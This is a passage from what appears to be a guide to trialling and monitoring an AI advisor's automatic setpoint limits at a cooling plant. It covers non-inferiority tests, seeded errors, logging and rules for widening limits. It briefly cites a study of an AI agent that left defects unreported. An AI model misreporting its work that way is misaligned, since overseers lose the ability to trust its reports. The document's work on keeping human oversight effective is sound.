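Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risks when a safeguard makes an activity safer, and so lose part of the protection. A driver with better brakes might follow the car ahead more closely. Lyons and colleagues raise a similar concern about pilots flying lower because Auto GCAS is switched on.

The comparison with pilots and drivers is imperfect because they choose the extra risk and may gain something from it, such as a shorter journey or an advantage in combat, while an operator does not choose how risky the advisor's next recommendation will be. With a safeguard in place, an operator can save time by checking less. That can be sensible for small changes, where the limits cap the possible harm, so it is harmful compensation only if operators also check large changes less.

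Yan's results could be an example of this if writing rules made people feel protected and so approve actions more readily. But feeling protected should also have raised their ratings of control, and it did not. The participants also had nothing real to lose, so the experiment is a poor test of how people trade safety against convenience.

At the plant, managers are better placed than operators to behave like the pilots who fly lower. A manager who trusts the monitor to keep every room below 25 °C might run the rooms at 24 °C instead of 22 °C to save electricity. The plant would then lose most of its safety margin, even if operators judged recommendations as well as before. A tester should therefore compare both room temperatures and the number of mistaken recommendations operators accept before and after the limits are introduced.

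## Designing a trial of limits, traces and confidence

No published study changed only the limit on automatic action, so a plant has to run its own trial to find out whether limits lead operators to accept more mistakes. Suppose operators at the cooling plant have so far approved every setpoint change. The supplier now wants the advisor to make small changes alone, by up to 1 °C an hour between 6 and 8 °C, and to ask only about larger ones. A simulator trial can compare the two arrangements before anyone changes the plant.

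### Two tests that must both pass

To support the supplier's claim, the trial must show both that operators' trust scores are higher with the limits than without them, and that operators accept wrong large recommendations at most slightly more often.

The tester can compare average trust scores in the ordinary way, but acceptance of wrong recommendations requires a non-inferiority test, a method from medical research. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, defines a non-inferiority trial as one that aims to show that a technology is not less effective than another by a clinically important amount, called the margin. Here the tester might set a margin of 10 percentage points and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the rise in acceptance of wrong recommendations. The limits pass if the whole interval lies below 10 points. If the true rise were 10 points or more, they would pass by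 chance at most 5% of the time.

A supplier may report instead that acceptance "did not differ significantly", which is a much weaker claim. Suppose ten operators work with limits and ten without, and each judges eight wrong recommendations. Those with limits accept 52 of 80 (65%) and the others 44 of 80 (55%). After allowing for similarity among each person's decisions, the confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 30. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the limits might still have raised acceptance from 55% to 85%. Small trials easily produce such results, so a supplier who relied on this argument would gain by testing fewer people.

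The margin should depend on what the plant can afford. If the advisor makes 100 large recommendations a year and 20 are wrong, a rise of 10 points means two more accepted mistakes, which would cost £4,000 at £2,000 each. A manager who thinks the benefits of the limits aren't worth that much needs a smaller margin. The tester must also fix the margin before seeing any results. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made bids, with a preregistered margin of $0.05 based on pilot data and a practical sense of what size of effect would matter.

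Drug trials are an imperfect model here. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) advises companies on using non-inferiority designs to show that a drug works, but not on using them to show that it is safe. Accepting a dangerous setpoint is closer to a safety problem, so a tester should also examine the most serious accepted mistakes individually, even if the average passes.

Because both tests must pass, the tester can run each at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. However, requiring both increases the chance of missing a true claim. If each test has an 80% chance of passing when the claim is true, and the two are independent, both will pass only 64% of the time.

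An operator who rejected every recommendation would also pass the test on wrong ones. The tester should therefore set a second margin, for the share of right recommendations that operators reject.

### Keeping the recommendations identical

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors being studied. In this trial, operators could approve every change or let the AI act automatically within limits, the trace could open with a plan or be a short list of checkable readings, and the confidence figure could be visible or hidden. Combining these options gives eight versions of the screen. In each version, operators see the same 40 large recommendations, eight of which are wrong.

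*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a smaller design of this kind. Its four groups received the same AI advice in one of two forms, with or without explanations. When every group gets the same advice on a yes-or-no decision, people can be right only by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, so any difference in accuracy between groups reflects how they responded to the advice.

If the advice varies as well, the comparison becomes hard to interpret. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and an overconfident one 64%. The experiment treated them as separate settings, but comparing the two groups directly would mix the effects of calibration and accuracy. Its random assignment of each participant to one of ten sequences of 30 problems is worth copying, because it kept the result from depending on a single order of cases.

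In a plant simulator, an operator's decision in one case can change the next. If an operator rejects a change at 14:00, the rooms will be cooler at 15:00, and the next recommendation may no longer be wrong. The tester can keep cases identical by resetting the simulated plant to a recorded state before each large recommendation.

With 184 operators, each of the eight versions has 23, but the comparison of limits with approval uses all 184. An estimate of how much more harm limits do with one trace than with another is twice as uncertain as that overall comparison, at about 13 points either way, and halving the uncertainty would take four times as many operators.

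The average effect of the limits over all versions can also mislead. If limits raised acceptance of wrong recommendations by 12 points with one trace and lowered it by 8 with the other, the average would be a rise of only 2 points. The tester should therefore name in advance the combination the plant intends to install, and recruit enough operators to test the limits in that combination. If the plant has already chosen its trace and confidence display, a trial with two groups is simpler and better.

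### Separating the limit from the belief in it

Operators might accept more mistakes because they believe the limits protect them, or because they have fallen into the habit of letting small changes pass. These causes have different remedies, so the tester needs a third group to tell them apart.

| Group | Small changes | What the tester tells operators |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The operator approves each one | Every change needs approval |
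| Limits, unexplained | The advisor makes them within the limits | The advisor makes some changes itself |
| Limits, explained | The advisor makes them within the limits | What the limits are, and that separate software enforces them |

If the group with explained limits accepts more wrong recommendations than the group with unexplained limits, operators are probably taking the explanation as reassurance about changes that the limits do not cover, and the supplier should rewrite it. If the group with unexplained limits already accepts more of them than the approval group, the automatic changes themselves are the cause, and operators might need more practice with large recommendations. Comparing the approval group with the explained-limits group tests the whole package, which is what the plant would buy.

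Telling a fourth group about limits that do not exist would add little in a scripted simulation, because those operators would see the same events as the group with real limits unless a limit blocked something. It would also deceive people who must later believe what the plant tells them about its safeguards.

The comparison fails if operators misunderstand what the tester told them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave participants a short quiz before they made 50 predictions, asking, for example, whether they could change their prediction after seeing advice. The plant's quiz should ask how far the advisor can move the setpoint on its own. The tester should retrain and retest operators who fail, because dropping them would remove the people most likely to have dangerous beliefs about the limits. At the end, the tester should ask the group with unexplained limits what limits they assumed,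 since some will have guessed.

### Where to put the errors

The main test needs errors beyond the limits, such as a recommendation of 9 °C on a night when the load will be too high. Each error needs a sign that an operator could find in two minutes, such as a gauge that contradicts the trace. If nobody could have caught an error, the trial can't measure reliance by whether operators accept it.

The tester should count errors inside the limits separately. Suppose the advisor raises the setpoint from 7 to 7.5 °C while one room is already warming. In the approval group, operators accept or reject the change. In the other groups, they have to notice and reverse it, which is harder. The tester should report how serious the unnoticed errors would have been as well as their number, since many will be too small to be worth a check.

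Some errors should also build up over several steps. For example, the weather feed might stick at the morning temperature while the advisor raises the setpoint from 7 to 8 °C, a quarter of a degree every 15 minutes, and then recommends 9 °C. The tester records how soon the operator steps in and how much the series has cost by then. Each such series counts as one error, because an operator who spots the stuck feed can stop all the later steps.

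The advisor can also fail by giving no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested incorrect advice and missing advice as separate kinds of first failure, because they associate incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. At the plant, the advisor might give no recommendation when a room needs cooler water. Operators who are good at questioning bad recommendations may still not notice that one is missing.

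How obvious the errors are also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* cites earlier work in which people judged a model to be less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy. An absurd recommendation in the first ten minutes might therefore make an operator suspicious for the rest of the session. The tester should give both groups the same errors and shuffle the order in the same way for each.

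### Deciding first or seeing the advice at once

Operators can commit to a decision before the recommendation appears, or see the recommendation from the start. The second arrangement cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Raees and Papangelis found that only four of their 22 studies used it, often in one of several experiments.

Asking for a first decision makes some of the seeded errors unusable. If that decision already matches the advice, the trial can't show whether the operator relied on the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. In the earlier example, the first decision matched six of the 20 wrong recommendations. At that rate, eight seeded errors would leave only five or six usable ones. Deciding first can also itself reduce overreliance, so the trial may miss a problem that would appear at the plant.

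It also doesn't make people independent of the advice, even if they are experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own assessment and then a second one with an AI's help. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure (a weight of advice of 0.51), whether or not this improved their assessment. The AI's influence seemed to be stronger under time pressure, so operators in the trial should have the same two minutes they would have at work.

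For these reasons, the main trial should show the recommendation at once. The tester can still estimate how often advice changes minds by adding a group that judges the same changes without an advisor. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used this method for data without first decisions. For each case, it took the share of the group without AI who disagreed with the recommendation as the room for change, and compared it with the change that occurred:

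inferred acceptance = change towards the AI ÷ share who disagreed without it

If 70% of operators refuse a bad change without the advisor and 45% refuse it with the advisor, the inferred acceptance is (70 − 45) ÷ 70, or 36%. This equals the rate of switching from a right decision to a wrong one in the earlier example, but no operator had to decide twice. The method doesn't work when everyone without the advisor already makes the choice it would recommend, because the advice then has no decisions to change. *Beyond AI advice* set acceptance to zero in such cases, which lowers the average. A tester could instead exclude these cases and report how many there were.

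### Rare errors and the first failure

Suppose an operator spends two minutes judging each recommendation. If the advisor is wrong once in five large recommendations, the operator will see eight mistakes among 40 recommendations, which take 80 minutes. If it is wrong once in 20, as it was in mild weather in an earlier example, eight mistakes take 160 recommendations and more than five hours. Making errors more common than they really are would shorten the trial, but an operator who caught a mistake ten minutes ago may behave quite differently from one who has not seen a mistake for weeks.

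In a classic flight-simulation study, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) asked 24 adults to do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while automation monitored four meters for faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, and participants had to catch any the automation missed. In the constant condition, the automation always detected 87.5% of faults for half the participants and 56.25% for the rest. In the variable condition, it alternated between the two rates. All participants knew the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

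The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, people with variable automation caught more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant-automation group improved but did not catch up with the others.

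Parasuraman and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the two constant rates, 87.5% and 56.25%, gave similar results. The experiment was too small to show that the error rate does not matter, just as a small trial cannot show that limits are harmless. But the results suggest that steady behaviour can make people less watchful even when errors are common. Under the limits, operators would see a steady run of half-degree changes, nearly all uneventful, which is one reason to worry that they would be less watchful when the next large recommendation came.

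Having other work to do also contributed to the missed failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. An operator who judges recommendations with nothing else to do will therefore probably look more careful than the same person on shift. The trial needs to give operators other work at the same time, such as answering alarms and watching pumps.

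People can lose vigilance within half an hour. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, except in one of the three versions of the task, where they did equally well in both periods.

A visible failure may make operators more attentive for a short time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with an AI agent that sometimes left defects it did not report. Participants resolved 12 of 24 of these defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. It is still a good reason to space out seeded errors, since catching one may help an operator catch the next.

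The tester can combine both kinds of evidence in one trial. Operators start with a run of 30 right recommendations, spread over several simulated shifts. Such a run is plausible, because with an advisor that is right 95% of the time, about one in five runs of that length would be free of mistakes. The advisor then makes its first mistake, which the tester reports separately, followed by a longer phase in which one recommendation in five is wrong. A randomly chosen part of each group should instead see the first mistake at the third recommendation, to show how much the long run matters.

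The first mistake gives only one judgment per operator, so its result is much less precise, though more realistic. With 92 operators in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of passing a margin of about 18 points, but a lower chance of passing a margin of 10.

### Whether operators learn the outcome

Feedback changes what the trial measures, because participants learn from it. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) tested five groups of 25 people who had to keep a target centred while an imperfect aid helped them look for threats. They used feedback after each trial of the task to adjust how often they followed and checked the aid. They also gave up some accuracy in finding threats to attend to the tracking task, because total performance depended on both.

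Trust may not adjust in the same way. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback while the automation's reliability changed from block to block. Their performance rose and fell with reliability, but their trust did not. Immediate feedback could therefore lead operators to catch more mistakes without changing their trust scores, and the tester might attribute their good judgment to the limits when it came from the feedback.

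The tester should give every group a short report in the same form at the start of each simulated shift, to reproduce the plant's delayed and incomplete feedback. The tester should also ask every group about trust at the same points in the trial, with separate questions for small automatic changes and large recommendations.

### Who takes part, and with which system

Crowd workers are cheap and numerous. The studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, mostly of novices, had 309 participants on average. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared teaching decisions made by tutors and by people from the online panel Prolific. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. With a written explanation alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. A trial with novices might therefore give wrong results about both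 how often operators accept the AI's mistakes and which trace helps them.

Trained people are harder to recruit, but it can be done. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 industrial decision-makers each used either a dashboard or a chat assistant for three tasks of increasing complexity. The researchers measured participants' data literacy beforehand and used it to balance the two groups. A tester could similarly balance groups of operators by years of experience. However, the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system later, and did not count how often they accepted its output.

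Novices are useful for finding confusing questions and errors that are too easy or too hard to spot. The final test should use operators, from several plants if necessary, and give them a reason to care about the result. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* received £2.50 for a median of 17 minutes' work, whatever they decided. For operators, a score that deducts more points for an overheated room than for a lost saving would be closer to the choice they face at work.

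A simulated advisor gives the tester full control, but operators may spot invented mistakes more easily than real ones. A live advisor makes real mistakes, but it will not make the same ones for every operator. The best compromise is to replay recommendations and traces that the advisor produced earlier, including some of its own mistakes, and to add invented ones where the records contain too few.

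### How many operators

The number depends on the acceptance rate p, the margin, and how often the tester is willing to be wrong. Suppose operators accept 55% of wrong recommendations, the margin is 10 points, and the limits in fact make no difference. For a one-sided error of 5% and power of 80% (the chance that the limits pass), each group needs:

judgments = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ margin² = 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 6.18 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 306

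The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% error and 80% power. The formula requires 306 independent judgments, and eight judgments by one operator are not independent, because some operators accept more of everything. If the correlation r between one person's judgments is 0.2 and each person judges m = 8 errors, the requirement grows by:

1 + (m − 1) × r = 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4

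So each group needs 306 × 2.4 ≈ 734 judgments, or about 92 operators. The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Operators in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Margin of 15 points | 41 |
| Margin of 5 points | 367 |
| Sixteen errors for each operator | 77 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 145 |
| Limits actually raise acceptance by 3 points | 186 |

Doubling the number of errors saves only 15 operators in each group. Even with unlimited errors, each group would still need about 61, because more judgments from the same people add little information about how operators differ. The last row matters most to a supplier who expects a small rise. A 3-point rise is within the margin, but the trial needs twice as many operators to show that reliably.

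With 92 operators in each group, the trust test has 80% power to detect a rise of about 0.37 standard deviations. Adding the group with unexplained limits would bring the total to 276. Few companies can spare that many cooling operators, so testing each person more than once is attractive.

### Testing each operator under both conditions

If every operator works both with and without the limits, the tester can compare each person with themselves. An operator who accepts nearly everything does so in both conditions, so this tendency cancels out. With eight errors in each condition and the same correlation of 0.2, the number of operators needed falls from 184 in total to about 31. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 32 people. They chose targets in a building under time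 pressure, using two kinds of display and an AI that was right 75% of the time. This sample was large enough to detect more overreliance with one of the displays.

Needing fewer participants depends on operators being consistent. If an operator's decisions with limits correlate at only 0.1 with their decisions without limits, the tester needs about 62 people. A single plant with 12 operators would still be too small, since it could reliably test only a margin of about 17 points.

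The danger is carry-over, in which one condition affects the next. An operator who gets used to letting changes through unchecked while the limits are in force may keep doing so when every change needs approval again. That would make the two conditions look alike, and similarity counts as success in a non-inferiority test. Learning can also carry over, because an operator who has caught a stuck weather feed once will look for it again.

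Half of the operators should therefore start with the limits and half without. This balances out the effect of ordinary practice, but not the effect of a habit that operators form only under the limits and keep afterwards. The tester can reduce this carry-over by holding the sessions some days apart, using different errors of similar difficulty, and letting operators practise each new arrangement before their responses are counted. The tester can also analyse the first session alone, since nothing can have carried over into it. If limits raise acceptance there but not in the combined results, carry-over is a likely reason.

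Some comparisons need separate groups. Operators who have heard how the limits work cannot forget it, so the tester can't test the same person first with the explanation and then without it. A mixed design, like that of Figliè and colleagues, varies such a factor between people and the other factors within each person.

### Analysing the results

A simple comparison of percentages ignores the fact that the same operators and the same errors appear many times. A mixed-effects model allows for both. For wrong recommendations, it could take this form:

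log-odds of acceptance = baseline + limits + trace + confidence display + session + operator + recommendation

The log-odds is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The effects of limits, trace, confidence display and session are fixed effects, which are averages that the tester wants to estimate or remove. The operator and recommendation terms are random effects, which allow for some people accepting more than others and some errors being more persuasive. If each operator works under both conditions, the model should also let the effect of the limits vary between operators. The tester can add terms for combinations, such as limits with a particular trace.

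If the trial contains only eight different errors, the results may not apply to other errors, however many operators take part. It would be better to prepare 24 errors and give each operator eight, balancing the sets so that every error appears equally often in each group.

The model estimates the effect of the limits in log-odds, but the margin is in percentage points. A 10-point rise multiplies the odds by 1.52 if it starts from 55%, but by 1.71 if it starts from 20%. The tester should therefore use the model to predict acceptance with and without the limits, average each set of predictions, and compare the difference in percentage points with the margin.

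Suppose the group without limits accepts 405 of 736 wrong recommendations (55.0%) and the group with limits accepts 420 (57.1%). The rise is 2 points, with a 90% interval from about −5 to 9, so the limits pass. In a trial of this size, they would fail if the observed rise were above about 3.4 points.

A second model should include the right recommendations as well and test whether limits affect acceptance of right and wrong recommendations differently. If acceptance of both rises by the same amount on the log-odds scale, operators have probably become more willing to accept recommendations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. An ordinary linear model is enough for trust, with each operator's score before the trial included as a baseline.

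The tester should decide beforehand how to treat missing decisions. At this plant, nothing happens without approval, so an unanswered request counts as a rejection. Everyone should stay in their assigned group, including those who misunderstood the limits.

A carelessly run trial can pass a non-inferiority test more easily, because carelessness usually hides differences between groups. If operators click without reading, or if all the errors are obvious, the two groups will look alike. One safeguard is to add a small third group whose screen describes every recommendation as "verified". If this group accepts no more wrong recommendations than the others, the trial may be unable to detect overreliance at all, and passing the test would be only weak evidence of non-inferiority.

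### The four possible outcomes

A trial can fail the non-inferiority test because the limits do harm or because it included too few operators. An interval from 11 to 25 points shows that the rise exceeds the margin. An interval from −2 to 12 does not show whether it does, so the supplier needs to test more operators rather than change the margin.

| Trust | Acceptance of wrong recommendations | What the result supports | Faults that could produce the same result |
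|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Rise within the margin | The supplier's claim, for these errors, operators and lengths of session | Errors too obvious or impossible to catch; careless participants; carry-over; sessions too short for habits to form |
| Higher | Rise not shown to be within the margin | If the whole interval is above the margin, operators feel safer and accept too many mistakes. If it crosses the margin, only that trust rose | Too few operators; harder errors or more side work in the group with limits; an explanation that overstates what the limits cover |
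| Not shown to be higher | Rise within the margin | Limits may still be worth having if they reduce harm, but not as a way to raise trust | Trust scores already near the top of the scale; a visible failure just before the questionnaire; operators unaware of the limits; any fault that makes the groups look alike |
| Not shown to be higher | Rise not shown to be within the margin | No support for the claim. If the whole interval is above the margin, the limits raise overreliance even without a measured rise in trust | Too few operators; limits so tight that they block good changes and annoy people; too little practice with the new arrangement |

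## Watching reliance in operation and deciding whether to widen the limits

A successful trial shows how operators behaved over a few simulated shifts. At the plant, errors are rarer and some outcomes appear late. Wear on a chiller, for example, may take months to show. If the advisor makes ten small changes a day and a fault takes a week to appear, it will have made about 70 more changes before anyone knows the first was wrong. Operators also form habits, and the supplier's updates to the model may leave the plant running a different advisor from the one it tested.

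### Starting without authority

The advisor should first run in shadow mode, in which the software records its recommendations from live data but operators don't see them and run the plant as before. This shows what operators decide without the advisor's influence, and how accurate the advisor is before operators filter out some of its mistakes. Nobody carries out these recommendations, so engineers have to estimate their results with a model of the plant, as they do for refused changes.

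In the next stage, operators see the recommendations and approve each one. Only after that does the advisor get authority to make small changes itself. The conditions covered in each stage matter more than its length. A winter in shadow mode doesn't test the advisor in heatwaves, so the plant should at first let it make those changes only in cool weather.

A model update calls for a shorter version of the same process. Engineers can run the new model on the last 200 logged cases and compare its recommendations with the old ones. They should examine any that changed and tell operators what is different. Otherwise, an operator who learned to doubt the old model's Monday morning forecasts may keep doubting them even if the new model's are good.

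### What to log

| Entry | Use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, trace, confidence, model version and screen wording | Links a change in behaviour to an update | Two updates on the same day are hard to separate |
| Operator's decision and short reason | Shows what people accept, change and refuse | A reason typed afterwards may not be the real one |
| Time from display to decision | Shows whether decisions are getting faster | A quick decision may reflect experience, and a slow one an interruption |
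| Trace sections and gauges opened | Shows whether the operator looked for evidence | Opening a page isn't reading it, and a glance at a wall gauge leaves no record |
| Outcome, and when it became known | Shows whether the decision was right | Refused changes have no outcome of their own |

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives similar advice for automated decisions about people. Its *Human review* recommends logging reviewers' decisions, including when they challenge or override the system and what they considered. A plant should ask operators for a reason when they accept a large recommendation as well as when they refuse one, because accepting would be easier if only refusals required typing.

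The log should record the wording shown on screen because it can affect whether operators accept a recommendation. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people sort security alerts with an AI's help in a simulated operations centre. Participants were more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language than hedged ones. If a supplier changed "9 °C may be suitable" to "Set 9 °C", operators might accept more recommendations even though the advisor had not improved.

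### Reading a 98% acceptance rate

Suppose operators accept 98 of the year's 100 large recommendations. The two they refused might have been the advisor's only mistakes, or two of 20 mistakes. As with the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's requests, we can tell whether these operators are careful only from cases with known outcomes.

The other entries in the log can help the supervisor decide where to look. If every decision takes four seconds and nobody opens a gauge, even when the advisor's confidence is low, the supervisor has reason to investigate. But the same pattern is harmless for half-degree changes that aren't worth checking.

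A recorded human decision may also involve very little judgement. The ICO found that employers using automated recruitment involved people inconsistently, even within one application process. A hiring manager might weigh a successful candidate's responses and profile but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Both would appear in a log as the manager's decisions. This evidence comes from real workplaces, but hiring is very different from plant control.

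Supervisors at the cooling plant can review all 100 large recommendations, preferably before they learn the outcome. They will have to check a random sample of the thousands of small changes, which lets them estimate how often the advisor is wrong. They should also examine suspicious cases, such as recommendations that operators accepted very quickly, but count them separately, because cases chosen because they look wrong will exaggerate the error rate.

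### Seeded errors in live use

Real mistakes may be too rare to show how well operators catch them. If the advisor is wrong in 5% of large recommendations, it will make about five such mistakes a year. Seeded errors can supply more cases.

Suppose operators refuse all of 30 seeded errors. They might still accept some wrong recommendations in the long run, because an operator who accepts 10% of them has about a 4% chance of refusing 30 in a row (0.9³⁰). When operators accept none of n seeded errors, the 95% upper bound on their true acceptance rate is:

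upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, the upper bound is 9.5%. A single acceptance among the 30 would raise it to about 15%. For the year's five real mistakes, the bound would be 45%. To show a rate below 5%, a plant needs 59 seeded errors with no acceptances, and to show a rate below 1%, it needs 299.

The formula assumes the 30 decisions are independent. If 12 operators made them and decisions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, the bound rises to about 12%. The bound also applies only to errors like the seeded ones. Operators who always notice a stale weather reading may still miss a type of error that the test did not include.

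The control software must hold back the command for a seeded recommendation, so that accepting it changes nothing. As soon as the operator decides, the screen should reveal the test and restore the advisor's real recommendation. Otherwise, the operator might adjust pumps for a change that won't happen. Testers should alter only the recommendation and its trace, never the live gauges, because operators use those for other decisions. They should also suspend the tests during alarms, heatwaves and repairs, and let someone on each shift cancel them.

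Mistakes within the automatic limits are harder to seed safely. Testing whether operators notice one would require the advisor to make a bad change or the screen to report a change that hadn't happened, so those tests belong in the simulator.

Seeding errors frequently changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Adding 30 seeded errors to a year with five real ones would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 27%, and operators would probably become more watchful. Seeding one error a month would take two and a half years to reach 30, and the model might change several times before then. The best compromise is to get most cases from regular simulator sessions and seed a few errors in live operation to see whether people behave similarly on shift.

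One option the ICO lists for keeping human review meaningful is "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, because two or three tests are too few to judge one person, and operators who fear punishment might start rejecting correct recommendations too.

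### When the system gets worse and trust does not change

Operators may not adjust their reliance when a system deteriorates, and a permanent warning may not help. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps two running scores from 0 to 1, one for its trustworthiness and one for the user's trust. If the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold, the screen shows a message asking the user to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance and law, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher introduced flaws, rated their severity, and sometimes prompted the model to correct or explain an answer.

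The system got worse 25 times, and the user's trust score did not change on 16 of those. The warning alone had almost no observable effect. The score stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps at which users trusted the system too much by this measure. When the researcher also prompted the model, the score changed on 19 of 21 steps, but it rose on 14 of them.

Ding and colleagues caution that the researcher chose when to prompt the model instead of randomising the timing. Eight of the 21 prompts followed a recent drop in trust, so the prompts may not have caused the changes that came after them. They present their findings as a description of the system, not of its users. The trust score depended mostly on whether people accepted each answer, and their ratings made up only about 15% of the weight. A person who noticed a flaw but accepted the answer anyway could have kept much the same score.

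The experiment is more useful as a lesson in how to build such a monitor. The system began every session by reporting that the user trusted it too little, because its own starting score of 0.925 came from a general benchmark, while users' trust scores started at 0.658 on average. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but triggered the fewest interventions. Corrections narrowed the gap between the two scores on all six occasions when trust was too high, but each correction automatically raised the system's own score, so the gap could close even if the user learned nothing. A plant would do better to count the wrong recommendations its operators accept than to subtract one such score from another. If it does use a reliability score, the score should be based on the advisor's record at that plant.

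In Malamas and Koutras's simulation, people settled into habits within one session. Some accepted recommendations faster and disagreed less as the session went on. Others became sceptical after early misleading recommendations and kept overriding the AI when it was right. The paper attributes the difference largely to early experience, but also states that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so early errors alone can't explain it. Some participants also weren't professional analysts. A plant could still watch for both patterns by comparing each operator's recent log with the same operator's logs from earlier months.

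### When to widen a limit

Suppose the plant wants to raise the top of the automatic range from 8 to 8.5 °C. About 40 of the year's 100 large recommendations fall in that band and would then take effect without operator approval. Neither a high acceptance rate nor high trust scores would be a good reason for the change.

The decision depends on whether approval is still worth its cost. Suppose shadow running and replays of past data give 150 recommendations in the band, three of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 5%, and the plant should use the higher figure. If a check catches 70% of errors and a mistake in this band costs at most £400, the check is worth at most 0.05 × 0.7 × £400 = £14. Each check costs £50, so the plant can drop it. If a mistake could cost £2,000, the check would be worth up to £70 and should stay.

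This calculation is dangerous if used alone. If operators had become so careless that they caught only 10% of errors, the check on a £2,000 mistake would be worth just £10, and the plant would have a reason to remove approval because nobody was doing it properly. The plant therefore also has to calculate what it would lose if nobody caught any errors. In the £400 case, that is up to 40 × 0.05 × £400 = £800 a year.

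A reasonable rule would be to widen the limit only if all of these hold:

1. On the pessimistic estimate of the error rate, approval costs more than it is worth.
2. The plant can afford the expected loss with no checks at all, and the worst single mistake.
3. Operators still refuse seeded errors outside the proposed range, to a bound the plant set in advance.
4. Engineers have confirmed that the software blocks commands beyond the new limit, and have measured how long a reversal takes.
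5. The evidence comes from the current model and from the conditions in which the new limit will apply.

Bilal and colleagues propose a similar "operational assurance contract" for AI agents in network and IT operations. It ties each level of authority to the tools an agent may use, the evidence required, independent checks, budgets, plans for staged introduction and reversal, and audits. Their survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or act in a closed loop. A supplier therefore can't use an agent's good record in diagnosis to justify letting it act automatically.

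The plant should widen one limit at a time, perhaps for four weeks. The old limit should return automatically unless someone renews the new one. The plant should also repeat the seeded tests afterwards, because operators would judge 60 large recommendations a year instead of 100 and might get worse at it.

### What should narrow it, and who decides

| Event | Response | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
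| A forbidden command gets through, or a monitor or key sensor fails | Stop all automatic changes | The software or any operator |
| Conditions go beyond those tested, such as a first heatwave | Require approval until they end | The software or any operator |
| The supplier changes the model, prompt or data feed | Require approval until replays and tests pass | Engineer |
| Ten or more of 100 automatic changes are wrong | Return to the previous range and look for a common cause | Engineer |
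| Operators accept too many seeded errors | Have a second person approve large changes, and reverse any recent widening | Supervisor |

The threshold of ten errors assumes the plant accepted an error rate of 5%. At that rate, and if errors are independent, a block of 100 changes would contain ten or more errors only about 3% of the time. If the rate rose to 15%, a block would reach the threshold about 94% of the time. These figures assume one count per block, and an engineer who recalculated after every change would get more false alarms.

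Limits on automatic action should be quicker and easier to narrow than to widen. Any operator should be able to suspend automatic changes without first proving that something is wrong. An engineer should present the evidence for widening a limit, and the supervisor should decide, with the reasons recorded. The supplier can provide data but shouldn't have a say in the decision, and neither should a manager whose bonus depends only on energy savings.

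### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's rules on human oversight apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the system, which the Article calls automation bias.

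These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product laws in Annex I. For most systems already in use by then, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A redesign of the advisor could therefore bring it under the rules if it counts as high-risk.

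It is not clear whether the energy-saving advisor counts as high-risk. One way a system can qualify is as a "safety component", which includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A failure of the advisor could let rooms overheat and damage computers. But under the new regulation, software meant only to optimise performance has no safety function, and the advisor seems to fit that description. The plant needs legal advice before it treats the advisor as optimisation software.

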